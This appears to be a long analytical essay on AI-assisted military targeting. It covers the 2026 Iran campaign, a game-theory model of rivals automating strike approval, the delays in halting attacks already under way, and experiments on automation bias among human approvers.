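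Most targeting work involves neither incoming missiles nor pilots cut off by jamming. CSIS reports that Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. On a ten-hour job, that is 582 minutes of gathering and 18 of analysis, so human judgement was far from the slowest step. But if software cuts the gathering to one minute, those 18 minutes become about 95% of the remaining time, and human judgement becomes the bottleneck.

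AI may already be making target preparation much faster. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, has said that preparing 1,000 targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003, and took one person two weeks in the Iran war, according to an opinion piece in Rudaw. That would make each person at least 650 times as productive. Palantir sells the software, so Sankar may be overstating the gain, but even a tenth of it would make each person at least 65 times as productive.

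An 18-minute check delays each strike by 18 minutes, but it does not have to reduce the number of strikes in a day. With twenty officers on duty at all times, each taking 18 minutes per target, a force can approve 1,600 targets a day. The delay would matter against a launcher crew that fires and hides within half an hour, but much less against a bridge or a factory. A force short of approvers can often train more, which is less drastic than giving up approval.

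In Iran, the pace of strikes was limited mostly by the supply of weapons, aircraft, crews and targets, rather than by human approval. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day by working through a list that planners had built up over years. The pace then eased, probably because long-range missiles, at about $3.5 million each, were scarce. It rose again once aircraft could fly safely over much of Iran and drop bombs that cost less than $100,000. After the tenth day it settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, which CSIS attributes to aircraft needing maintenance, crews needing rest, and a shrinking target list. Rudaw cites a *Washington Post* report that Maven could process 5,000 targets a day, at least ten times as many as US forces were striking. People did cause some of the delay, since CSIS notes that staff need time to validate new targets, but removing human approval would not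 have reduced the need for maintenance and rest.

### Rivals will automate

A government that trusts its own officers to approve attacks may still fear that its rival will stop requiring human approval. Russia's V2U drone can reportedly already attack without an operator, and changing a setting can remove the approval step overnight from weapons that now have it. Since a rival's software is hard to inspect, a cautious government may feel it has to assume that the rival's weapons will attack without approval.

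Game theory can test whether that fear justifies automating. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, two countries each choose whether to keep human approval or automate. The first number in each cell is country A's payoff. A country that automates alone gains 6 from its military edge, but the added risk of losing control subtracts 2, leaving 4. The slower country loses 10. If both automate, neither has an edge and each loses 6. This loss is larger than the 2 for automating alone because the two forces may also trigger each other.

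| | B keeps approval | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval** | 0, 0 | −10, 4 |
| **A automates** | 4, −10 | −6, −6 |

If B keeps approval, A gets 4 by automating and 0 by keeping approval. If B automates, A gets −6 by automating and −10 by keeping approval. Automating is therefore A's dominant choice, meaning that it is better whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both automate and get −6 each, although each would have got 0 if both had kept approval. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and supporters of automation usually have this version of the arms race in mind.

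Automation is dominant only if two conditions hold. When one side automates alone, the harm from losing control must be less than its advantage of 6. When both sides automate, the harm must be less than the 10 that the slower side loses.

| Cost of lost control if A automates alone | Cost to each if both automate | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | Automate whatever B does |
| 7 | 9 | Do the same as B |
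| 2 | 12 | Do the opposite of B |
| 7 | 12 | Keep approval whatever B does |

For weapons that are fast but unreliable, the most realistic case may be the one in which A should do the same as B. Each side would gladly keep human approval if it were sure the other would too. With those numbers, A should keep approval as long as it thinks B is less than 50% likely to automate. Two governments could both automate out of fear, even though neither wanted to. Evidence about what the rival is doing would then help a government more than a faster weapon would.

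Restraint is still possible in a prisoner's dilemma if the countries face the choice repeatedly. If each can see each year what the other did, and would respond to automation by automating permanently, then a country that breaks the restraint gains 4 in the first year and loses 6 in every later year. Restraint is worthwhile for any government that values each year at least 40% as much as the year before. This reasoning fails if the governments cannot see each other's choices, or if one year's advantage is enough to win the war.

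The table also leaves out some sensible options. A government can build weapons able to attack alone but keep requiring human approval until it sees its rival stop requiring it. It can also respond to a rival's automation by other means, and the useful response may be to fight over something that speed doesn't help with. Iran, which did not try to match American targeting software, used speedboats, mines, drones and missile boats to close the Strait of Hormuz, through which a fifth of the world's oil and gas supply passes (Sullivan, 2026, *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*).

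### Losing costs more than losing control

The US government has endorsed a version of this premise. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, issued a memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. Under the heading "Speed Wins", Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

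Hegseth did not define "alignment". He probably meant what AI researchers mean by it, which is how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend. But the word could also mean agreement between offices, since the surrounding sentences are about how fast the department learns and adopts new systems. Hegseth ordered officials to report "deployment velocity" every month and to get the latest commercial models into use within 30 days of public release. The unclassified text does not order an end to human approval of strikes, so it would be wrong to cite it as a decision to take people out of the loop.

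The memorandum does affect control in other ways. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to eliminate, and created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The memorandum also covers very different systems, from chatbots for three million staff to AI agents that help "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it). Adopting a chatbot a year earlier is worth an error in a travel form. Hegseth offered no figures to show that the same judgement holds for software that helps to choose targets.

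Hegseth required AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". Anthropic, whose Claude model powered Maven's language features, refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, as CSIS recounts.

Whether Hegseth's judgement is right depends on the war. Automation is worth its risk when

rise in the chance of winning × cost of defeat > rise in the chance of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe.

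In the earlier example, uncontrolled escalation was a catastrophe that did 10,000 units of harm. If automation raises the chance of winning by five percentage points and defeat would do 100 units of harm, automation may add at most 0.05 points to the risk of that catastrophe. The limit rises to 0.5 points if defeat would do 1,000 units of harm, and to five points if defeat would be as bad as the catastrophe itself. A country fighting for its survival, as Ukraine is, can therefore reasonably accept weapons that a great power should refuse in a limited war. The United States faced no threat of conquest by Iran, so the argument was much weaker in that war.

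Shorter tests bring a system into service sooner, but they make the formula harder to use because they leave a government less able to estimate how much risk it has added.

### Whether faster campaigns make shorter wars

Speed may also save lives, because a shorter war may kill fewer people overall even if the fighting is more violent. Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran supports, joined the Iran war on 2 March. According to Sullivan, Israel's response had killed nearly 3,700 people in Lebanon and displaced 1.2 million by mid-June. That is about 35 deaths a day, so ending that part of the war a week earlier might have saved around 240 lives. Missiles that Iran never got to launch would also have killed people.

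Better software may also reduce mistakes. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, argues in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* that people and machines can check each other's work. The argument is reasonable, but Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that a strike on a school in Minab killed more than 170 people on the first day of the campaign.

The weak point of the humanitarian case is its assumption that the amount of violence is fixed and speed only makes it end sooner. The launcher example had a fixed list of 600 launchers, but real target lists grow. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day and more than 13,000 by 6 April, according to CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). If the enemy doesn't give in when the first list runs out, a staff that can find targets quickly will produce a second, and the faster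 campaign may kill more people.

Leaders also have a poor record when they predict short wars. In 1914 Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks but fought for more than four years. Saddam Hussein expected a quick victory over Iran in 1980, but the war lasted eight years. In February 2003 the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said that a war in Iraq might last six days or six weeks, and doubted that it would last six months. American troops reached Baghdad in three weeks, but the last of them did not leave until 2011.

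This list is selective, because people remember failed predictions better than accurate ones. Israel won in six days in 1967, and the ground war to free Kuwait took 100 hours in 1991. But the failed predictions share an error that matters for automation. Rumsfeld, for example, was roughly right about how long it would take to defeat Iraq's army, but wrong about how long Iraqis would go on fighting. Faster targeting can help defeat an army sooner, but it has much less effect on how long people keep fighting.

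### The campaign against Iran

Trump administration officials projected that the 2026 campaign would take several weeks but acknowledged that it might run longer. The forecast was accurate for the air war, which lasted 38 days. US forces struck an average of about 340 targets a day, and Maven helped plan and coordinate the strikes. In the second week, President Trump said there was "practically nothing left to target".

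The war went on. The two governments agreed to a two-week ceasefire on 8 April, which the United States later extended indefinitely on its own. In June they signed a memorandum that the Arms Control Association describes as having ended the war, but by late July the ceasefire was collapsing and US forces were attacking again. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) shows that in early December, more than nine months after the first strikes, talks had stalled and the two sides were still exchanging fire, although less intensely than at the start. The United States was also blockading Iranian ports.

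On 2 March, Trump named four aims, quoted in The Intercept (2026): to destroy Iran's missile capabilities, to destroy its navy, to keep it from ever obtaining a nuclear weapon, and to stop it supporting armed groups abroad. He had also urged Iranians to take over their government, and on 6 March he demanded "unconditional surrender". Information about the results comes mostly from Sullivan's June review and Jacobson's (2026) *Fact-checking Trump's claims about how the Iran war is going*, published in August.

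| Aim | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy the missiles | After a month, US officials thought the strikes had destroyed a third of the arsenal and probably destroyed, damaged or buried another third. Iran hit a US base in Jordan with missiles in July. | Sullivan; Jacobson |
| Destroy the navy | US forces destroyed 161 vessels, but Iran still closed the Strait of Hormuz. | Sullivan |
| Prevent a nuclear weapon | US intelligence judged that Iran needed less than a year to build one, the same estimate as after the strikes of June 2025. | Sullivan |
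| End support for armed groups | The groups are weaker, partly because of earlier wars, but Iran has shown no willingness to stop. | Sullivan |
| Change the regime | Khamenei's son succeeded him and the system of government survived. | Sullivan |

The campaign came closest to achieving its naval aim, but it did not achieve the purpose behind that aim. By mid-July the war had cost the United States at least $37.5 billion in direct military spending, and 18 American service members had died by the end of the month. Shuker and Milburn (2026) even claimed in July, in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*, that Iran was dictating the terms of peace. Trump disagrees with such verdicts. In March he called Iran's new leadership "more reasonable", and in November he said that bombing was the only long-term answer. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, told Congress that the strikes had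 set back Iran's ability to build missiles and drones by years. That delay may prove very valuable, but it is less than Trump set out to achieve.

One war is enough to refute the claim that a very high tempo guarantees political success, but not to show that a slower campaign would have done better. If there had been fewer strikes in the first week, Iran might have fired many more missiles and still kept its nuclear material. Some of the aims may also have been unachievable at any speed. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, told Jacobson that air strikes alone cannot remove Iran's remaining ability to build a bomb.

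The campaign also did not clearly test what happens when a force gives up human approval. Cooper said people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, but RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* considers the degree of human oversight unclear. The United States was also far stronger than Iran and would have controlled the air with or without Maven. In a war between equals, a small advantage in tempo might decide which side loses its air force first, and the Iran campaign provides almost no evidence about that.

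It does allow a rough estimate of how much time faster strikes could have saved. Had US forces kept up the first day's pace, they would have hit 13,000 targets in 13 days and finished the air campaign 25 days sooner. Nearly eight months of ceasefires, talks, blockade and renewed strikes followed, and a faster campaign would have shortened them only if it had made the two governments more willing to agree.

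## What it takes to halt an attack under way

A government that wants to stay able to halt attacks has to know which ones it could still call off, how long that would take, and how many more strikes would land in the meantime. The answers depend on both the weapons and the people who have to notice a problem and give the order.

### Five kinds of stopping

"Stopping an attack" can mean at least five different things.

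| Act | What it stops | What it leaves going |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding approval | A strike that nobody has launched yet | Weapons already on their way |
| Aborting a weapon | One weapon in flight | All the others |
| Recalling a force | Aircraft or ships that can turn back | Anything they have already fired |
| Pausing operations | New strikes, for a time | Weapons already on their way |
| Deactivating a system | Everything the system would do next | Weapons it has already released |

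Withholding approval is the easiest way to stop an attack, because no order has to reach a weapon. Aborting a weapon in flight requires a working link to it and someone watching. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, describes a case from NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo. An American crew fired a weapon with a camera in its nose at a suspected radar in Serbia and steered it by video. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field several hundred metres away.

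Whether a force can be recalled depends on the vehicle. The US Department of Defense points out that its nuclear bombers may be recalled, while its intercontinental ballistic missiles can reach their targets within minutes. A bomber crew may have hours to receive an order and turn round. A ballistic missile burns its fuel in the first few minutes and then coasts, so it can't turn back, and a leader can stop it only before launch. Some weapons in the automatic plan fly for as long as two hours, which leaves time for a recall, but those that have lost their communication links can't be recalled.

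Ending a pause can set off a mistaken attack. After an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado in Iraq on 24 March 2003, killing its crew, the army kept its Patriots on standby. On 2 April one battery's radar showed an incoming missile that did not exist, and an operator switched the battery to "ready". Because the battery was in automatic firing mode, this made it fire, and its missile killed the pilot of an American F/A-18.

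The Patriot crews could at least shut the systems down by hand, because they were stationed next to them. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, also by Scharre, notes that a software "kill switch" for a distant weapon works only if the communications link is up and the weapon still responds to commands.

### The halting delay

Halting an attack takes four steps. Someone notices that the attack should stop, someone with authority decides to stop it, the order reaches the weapons, and the weapons stop. The table gives invented times for a software fault in the launcher war. The last two steps add up to the two hours and ten minutes promised in the plans.

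| Step | Automatic plan | Supervised plan |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 6 hours | 3 hours |
| Deciding | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Transmitting | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Complying | 1 hour 50 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Full halting delay | 9 hours | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| Strikes during the delay | 75 | about 10 |

The number of strikes comes from a simple formula:

further attacks = attack rate × delay + attacks by weapons with a lost link.

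The automatic plan, at 200 strikes a day, would make about 17 strikes in the two hours it takes to stop after the leader's order. The supervised plan, at 60 a day, would make an average of about 0.4 in its ten-minute delay. A force making 1,000 strikes a day, roughly the pace of the first day in Iran, would make about 83 in two hours. To limit that to 17, it would have to cut the delay to 24 minutes.

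The delay in the formula ends when every weapon that can still receive the order has stopped. The second term adds any strikes the other weapons make after that. This term is zero in the launcher war because the two hours already cover the weapons with lost links. But if five drones had lost their links with four missiles left on each, they could make up to 20 more strikes, more than all the other weapons combined.

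The formula gives an average, but real attacks often come in waves. Suppose the automatic plan launches a wave of 50 weapons every six hours and each weapon flies for two hours. A halt order given at a random time then has a one in three chance of coming while a wave is in the air. The average is still about 17 further strikes, but the leader will see either 50 or none.

Breaking the delay into steps shows where an improvement would help most. Halving the time to notice the fault would prevent 25 strikes under the automatic plan, and halving the time to comply would prevent about eight. If the reason for stopping is political, such as a call the president has just taken from the enemy capital, there is no fault to notice, and most of the avoidable delay comes while the cabinet decides.

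People can know at once that something is wrong and still take a long time to find out what. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the operators faced some 2,000 alarms. They took eight minutes to discover that one valve was wrongly closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. The Apollo 13 astronauts heard a bang and felt a jolt, but they and the ground controllers needed 17 minutes to trace the cause. Scharre uses both cases to show how complex machinery delays the right correction. A commander, however, can often stop an attack without knowing what the fault is.

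A staff could therefore pause as soon as it became suspicious and investigate afterwards. Halfway through the automatic plan, with 300 launchers left, an hour's pause prevents about eight strikes. If the suspicion is right and every strike is hitting the wrong vehicle, the pause doesn't allow the enemy to fire any extra missiles, because the strikes were not destroying launchers. If the suspicion is wrong, every launcher survives an hour longer and the enemy fires 12 or 13 more missiles. If a wrong strike does as much harm as an enemy missile, the staff should pause when it thinks a fault is more than 60% likely. If a wrong strike is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 33%. With only 50 launchers left, these thresholds fall to 20% and 8%, so a staff should become quicker to pause as the target list shrinks.

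### Operational risk and shared faults

This way of thinking about weapons draws heavily on Scharre's 2016 paper, which examines how dangerous autonomous weapons are when they fail, leaving aside whether they are lawful. An operator keeps control of a machine by predicting what it will do and correcting it when the prediction is wrong. Operational risk combines the probability of losing that control with the consequences. The consequences depend on damage potential, Scharre's term for the harm a failing weapon could do before someone corrects it or it stops by itself. A weapon has more damage potential if it carries more ammunition, attacks faster, reaches further or takes longer to correct. An autonomous weapon can therefore be riskier than a human-controlled one even if it fails less often.

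Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its crew has chosen. The Israeli Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, and its operators may be unable to call it back. Each can hit only one target, so the difference in danger appears mainly when a force launches many. If a force launched one every five minutes, then discovered that the homing device could mistake civilian radars for military ones and stopped immediately, at most one HARM would still be in the air, compared with about 30 Harpies.

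Copies of a weapon usually share their software, and therefore its faults. If 100 weapons are in the air and each has an independent 2% chance of hitting the wrong target, two will go wrong on average, and the chance that ten or more do is about one in 29,000. If there is instead a 2% chance that a shared fault sends all 100 to the wrong targets, the average is still two, but the chance of ten or more errors is one in 50. A government can apologise for two wrong strikes, but a hundred in one afternoon could look like a deliberate attack on a neutral country, or destroy much of an allied brigade.

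Something similar happened when eight American F-22 fighters crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Their onboard computers shut down, and the air force nearly lost all eight aircraft. The date line's location was well known, but testing had not revealed what the software would do there. Eight human navigators would probably not have all made the same mistake at the same point.

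Scharre argues that people's errors vary, which protects an army from mass failure. That is broadly right, but people share faults too. Twenty officers who approve strikes from the same outdated map will all approve bombing a new school that the map doesn't show. Shared software also has an advantage, since engineers who find a fault can repair every copy.

The ability to halt matters most when many weapons share the same fault. An isolated error doesn't make the next weapon more likely to fail, so stopping the whole force prevents few mistakes relative to the number of strikes it gives up. But after the first sign of a shared fault, almost every strike that a halt prevents may have been a mistake. The same fault, or a hacker who exploits it, may also have disabled the software that receives the halt order.

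Testing reduces the risk but can also make a weapon seem safer than it is. An air-defence system that mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy once in 10,000 encounters will pass most tests, but it will make about 200 of these mistakes in a campaign with two million encounters. The Patriots in Iraq may have had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft, and two of their 11 engagements each destroyed one. Human operators then stopped further shootings.

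Scharre reasoned mostly by analogy from reactors, spacecraft and airliners, because in 2016 few autonomous weapons existed to study. The analogies support the claim that complicated systems fail in ways nobody foresaw, but a government can't use them to estimate how often its drones will fail this way.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

A well-documented trading failure shows how much damage a late halt can do. On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because it took about 45 minutes to stop a faulty program. The stock market regulator's account, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (US Securities and Exchange Commission, 2013), describes how a technician installed new trading software on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the setting that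 had once switched that code on. The old code could no longer count purchases and stop when an order was full, because Knight had moved that function in 2005 without retesting the rest.

When the market opened, the eighth server began filling customers' orders and did not stop. It turned 212 orders into millions, which produced 4 million trades. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million per minute of delay.

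Knight had a chance to notice the fault before it did any harm. From about 8:01 its computers sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned an error in the old code, and trading did not open until 9:30. But Knight had not designed the e-mails as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw an unusually large holding of shares building up, but their monitoring tool gave no automatic warning, did not display the firm's limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

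Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the cause while the program kept trading. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then began running the old code too.

If the losses built up evenly, a rule to disconnect after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million. The true figure might have been lower, since the attempted repair made losses grow faster in the later minutes. Transmitting an order to stop and complying with it should have been easy for Knight, which had no enemy jamming its signals and no weapons two hours from home. Knight failed at noticing the problem and deciding to stop, which are no easier in war.

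The case also suggests that automation can help halt an attack. The account that filled up with unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected the limit to the trading program. According to the SEC, Knight also lacked a control that compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it. A force could build a similar check into targeting software. If intelligence officers believe the enemy has 600 launchers, the software could suspend all strikes once it has identified 700. This check would take a fraction of a second, though an enemy could trigger it by building 100 decoys.

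### Limits built into weapons

A designer can also make a weapon stop without an order, which helps when the order might not arrive. Each way of doing this has a disadvantage in combat.

A time limit ends the search after a set period. If the force that launches a Harpy every five minutes limits each one to half an hour, it has six in the air at any moment instead of 30, so a fault discovered late does less damage. But to keep 30 searching, it would have to launch 60 an hour instead of 12. An enemy that learns the limit can also keep its radars switched off until the time runs out. The Hague Convention of 1907 set a similar limit for drifting contact mines, requiring them to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them.

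An area limit confines the search to a box on the map. It works well when the box contains little except targets. The American CAPTOR, a mine that sat on the deep seabed and released a torpedo, listened only for submarines, and friendly crews knew which waters to avoid. Area limits are harder to use on land. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States developed the LOCAAS, a small flying weapon, to find missile launchers that fire and then drive away, which is almost exactly the invented government's problem. It could fly 70 miles and search a box of 62 square miles.

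The LOCAAS passed its tests, but the Pentagon never put it into service. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains that defence leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially over larger areas or longer missions. A smaller search area would have been safer but less useful. A launcher that starts in the middle of a circular search area of 62 square miles and drives off at 40 kilometres an hour gets out in about 11 minutes. Doubling the radius gives the weapon twice as long to find the launcher, but it also quadruples the area and, on average, the number of innocent lorries in it. CNAS notes that a data link could have eased the problem, but it would have added cost and created new weaknesses for an enemy to exploit.

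A timer or a command can trigger self-destruction. The loss is small for a cheap one-way drone but large for an aircraft that could have returned to base. In both cases, wreckage and fuel still fall on whoever is below.

The designer must also decide what a weapon does when it loses its link. Scharre describes three possible rules, listed in the last three rows of the table. The first row adds a stricter one.

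| Default on a lost link | Attacks targets that people have already approved | Uses lethal force to defend itself | Attacks new targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort | No | No | No |
| Fail-safe | Yes | No | No |
| Fail-dangerous | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fail-deadly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The term "fail-safe" is misleading for a leader who wants to stop a war. A fail-safe weapon won't choose a new target after it loses contact, which limits the harm from some faults. But it will still hit a target that an officer approved in the morning, even if the two governments signed a ceasefire at noon. Only the abort rule prevents this, by making the weapon call off its attack when it loses contact. The drawback is that the enemy can also stop attacks by jamming communications.

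Staged release means sending weapons in batches and checking the results before sending more. Suppose the staff in the launcher war needs half an hour to check each batch, and the next batch then takes two hours to reach its targets. The table compares the original automatic plan with three versions of staged release.

| Release | Delay to the campaign | Extra enemy missiles | Strikes before the first check |
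|---|---|---|---|
| 20 weapons, then the other 580 | 2.5 hours | about 60 | 20 |
| Six batches of 100 | 12.5 hours | about 160 | 100 |
| Thirty batches of 20 | 3 days | about 910 | 20 |

All three need far fewer extra missiles than the supervised plan, which needs 2,100. The small trial batch looks worthwhile. It would catch a fault that was in the software from the start, as Knight's was, provided the staff can tell a burnt launcher from a burnt lorry. It would miss a fault that appears later, for instance after a software update, so the force should send a new trial batch after every change. The trial also warns the enemy, whose crews may spend those two and a half hours hiding their launchers.

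### How an enemy can use a stop signal

If a weapon can be ordered to stop, an enemy may be able to stop it too. During the Cold War, American missiles on test flights usually carried explosives that controllers could set off by radio if the missiles went off course. Strategic Air Command, which ran the country's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, refused to put these explosives on operational missiles. The journalist Eric Schlosser, quoted in Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, explains that the command feared the Soviets might find a way to blow up all the missiles in flight. General Power, quoted on the same page, feared that people with inside knowledge could use such a device to turn the missiles into duds.

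The problem of the shared fault arises here too, but the fault would be in the safety device. Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, argued that a country could protect a system for destroying its missiles after launch against enemy interference, and should have one in case of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

Modern cryptography supports Frankel on forgery. The sender of a stop order can attach a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute, and include a serial number so that an enemy cannot record the order and replay it later. If the code is 64 bits long, a guess has about one chance in 18 billion billion of being right. The realistic dangers are a stolen key and a programming error. If each weapon has its own key, a thief who steals one key can stop only one weapon.

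A code proves who sent an order, but it doesn't help the order get through jamming. A stop order is easier to get through than a pilot's video, because it needs only a few hundred bits, which the sender can repeat for several minutes, while video needs a steady stream of perhaps a million bits a second. Jamming that keeps a pilot from flying a drone may therefore still let a stop order through. Scharre also suggests keeping a crewed vehicle near the drones, since jam-resistant links have a shorter range and carry less data.

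If no message gets through, the outcome depends on what the weapon is set to do without one. During the Cold War, American nuclear bombers on alert would fly to a set point and turn back unless they received a further order, so an enemy who jammed that order would have stopped the attack. If the rule is to carry on unless told to stop, jamming blocks the order to stop, and the attack continues even if the government that launched it wants it to end.

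A government can estimate the cost of having weapons turn back or ditch when their link fails, instead of carrying on. Suppose the enemy jams 40 of every 100 weapons, and every weapon that attacks hits its target. If jammed weapons carry on, 100 weapons score 100 hits, but up to 40 could still strike after a halt order. If jammed weapons turn back or ditch, none of the 40 would strike, but the force needs about 167 weapons to score 100 hits. The extra 67 weapons would cost about $235 million at $3.5 million each, the price of the long-range missiles used against Iran, but only about $3.4 million if they were drones at $50,000 each. Keeping the ability to halt is therefore much more affordable with cheap weapons, unless the enemy can jam nearly all of them.

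### The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia

Russia appears to have used drones that cannot receive a stop order. On 6 July 2026, one exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. *The New York Times* reported on 24 August that an experimental AI system had guided the drone without an operator. According to Meduza's summary of the newspaper's evidence, *NYT* (2026), the drone was a Molniya flying in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals. Investigators found cameras and small Nvidia computers in the wreckage, but no antennas for contact with an operator.

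The investigators believe operators program the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where its software picks out an object it has learned to recognise, such as a propane tank. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that this drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded there. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians. The experts in Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) go slightly further and believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

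The evidence comes largely from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in how the story is told. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed the computers inside, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. The newspaper's article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Still, a missing antenna is fairly strong evidence that a drone could not be controlled remotely, because it would have no way to receive a signal.

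Russia's decision to leave out the antenna makes more military sense as protection against jamming and detection than as a defence against hackers. A jammer has no radio link to cut, and Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, reported three days before the strike that ordinary drone detectors may not give early warning of the new Molniyas. Scharre had considered cutting the link to keep hackers out and thought it a strange choice, because malware can still get in during maintenance and the owner gives up any chance of regaining control.

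The defenders could still stop the drones. Ukrainian interceptor drones shot down AI-equipped Molniyas for the first time in late June, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026). The Russian operators were sending the drones in waves and could only stop the attack by not launching the next wave.

The strike shows that at least one army has accepted a weapon it cannot recall, though none of these reports suggests that the operators wanted to call the drone back. Ukraine is testing drones in Crimea that also choose their own targets. If Moscow had agreed to a ceasefire while those six drones were in the air, it could have cancelled the next wave, but it would have had to rely on Ukraine to shoot down the six.

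## Human approval under time pressure

Nobody could refuse the strike once Russia's drones had left for Zaporizhzhia. Most targeting systems still let a person refuse an attack, and governments cite that person's approval of each one as proof that people are in control. In a fast operation, that person may have only seconds to decide and may have seen only the software's summary.

### Formal and real power to refuse

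An officer has formal power to refuse an attack if the rules require the officer's consent. That power is real only if the officer would probably refuse a bad recommendation and the refusal would stop the attack. An officer who approves every recommendation, good or bad, has formal power that makes no difference to the outcome.

An approver's real power over a decision depends on having time to examine the system's recommendation, information from outside the system, an understanding of how the system fails, and freedom to refuse without fear of severe personal consequences. An officer with an hour to spare and full freedom to refuse will still approve a bad strike if the only evidence available is wrong.

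On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told headquarters it was a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, suggests that people who want a human in the loop for nuclear weapons presumably imagine someone like Petrov.

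Petrov's case met all four conditions, though some only barely. He had a few minutes to decide. Ground radars, which worked independently of the satellites, showed nothing. He was an engineer who knew that the satellite system was new, and he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. His freedom to say no was the least secure of the four, since his superiors later reprimanded him for not keeping the log properly. But if the missiles had been real, the radars would have detected them some minutes later, so Soviet leaders would have lost only part of their warning time if he had wrongly said no.

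In 2003, an American Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado that its screen showed as a radar-homing missile heading straight for the battery. The crew was free to wait, but believed it might be killed if it did. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry (2004), it had about a minute to decide. It could not see the wider picture of the airspace because the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, and its training had concentrated on recognising threats, not false alarms. The inquiry thought that if the crew had held its fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

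The second Patriot shootdown involved a different problem. Switching a battery to "ready" made it fire. A person who doesn't know what a control will do in the current mode can approve an attack without meaning to.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong. It causes two kinds of error. People miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, or they follow a wrong instruction despite evidence against it.

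*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which students flew a simulated aircraft and watched its gauges, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention a problem, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though gauges they knew to be reliable showed it was wrong.

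Students might have lacked practice, so a later experiment on specialists is more worrying. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade a series of breast scans, each shown with a grade supposedly suggested by AI. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
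|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced doctors, who were not under fire, graded fewer than half of the scans correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports the largest experiment in a military setting. The researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to identify aircraft as belonging to their own forces or an enemy's. Participants gave a first answer and could change it after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. The people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Participants also gave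 more weight to human or AI advisers that the researchers described as highly competent.

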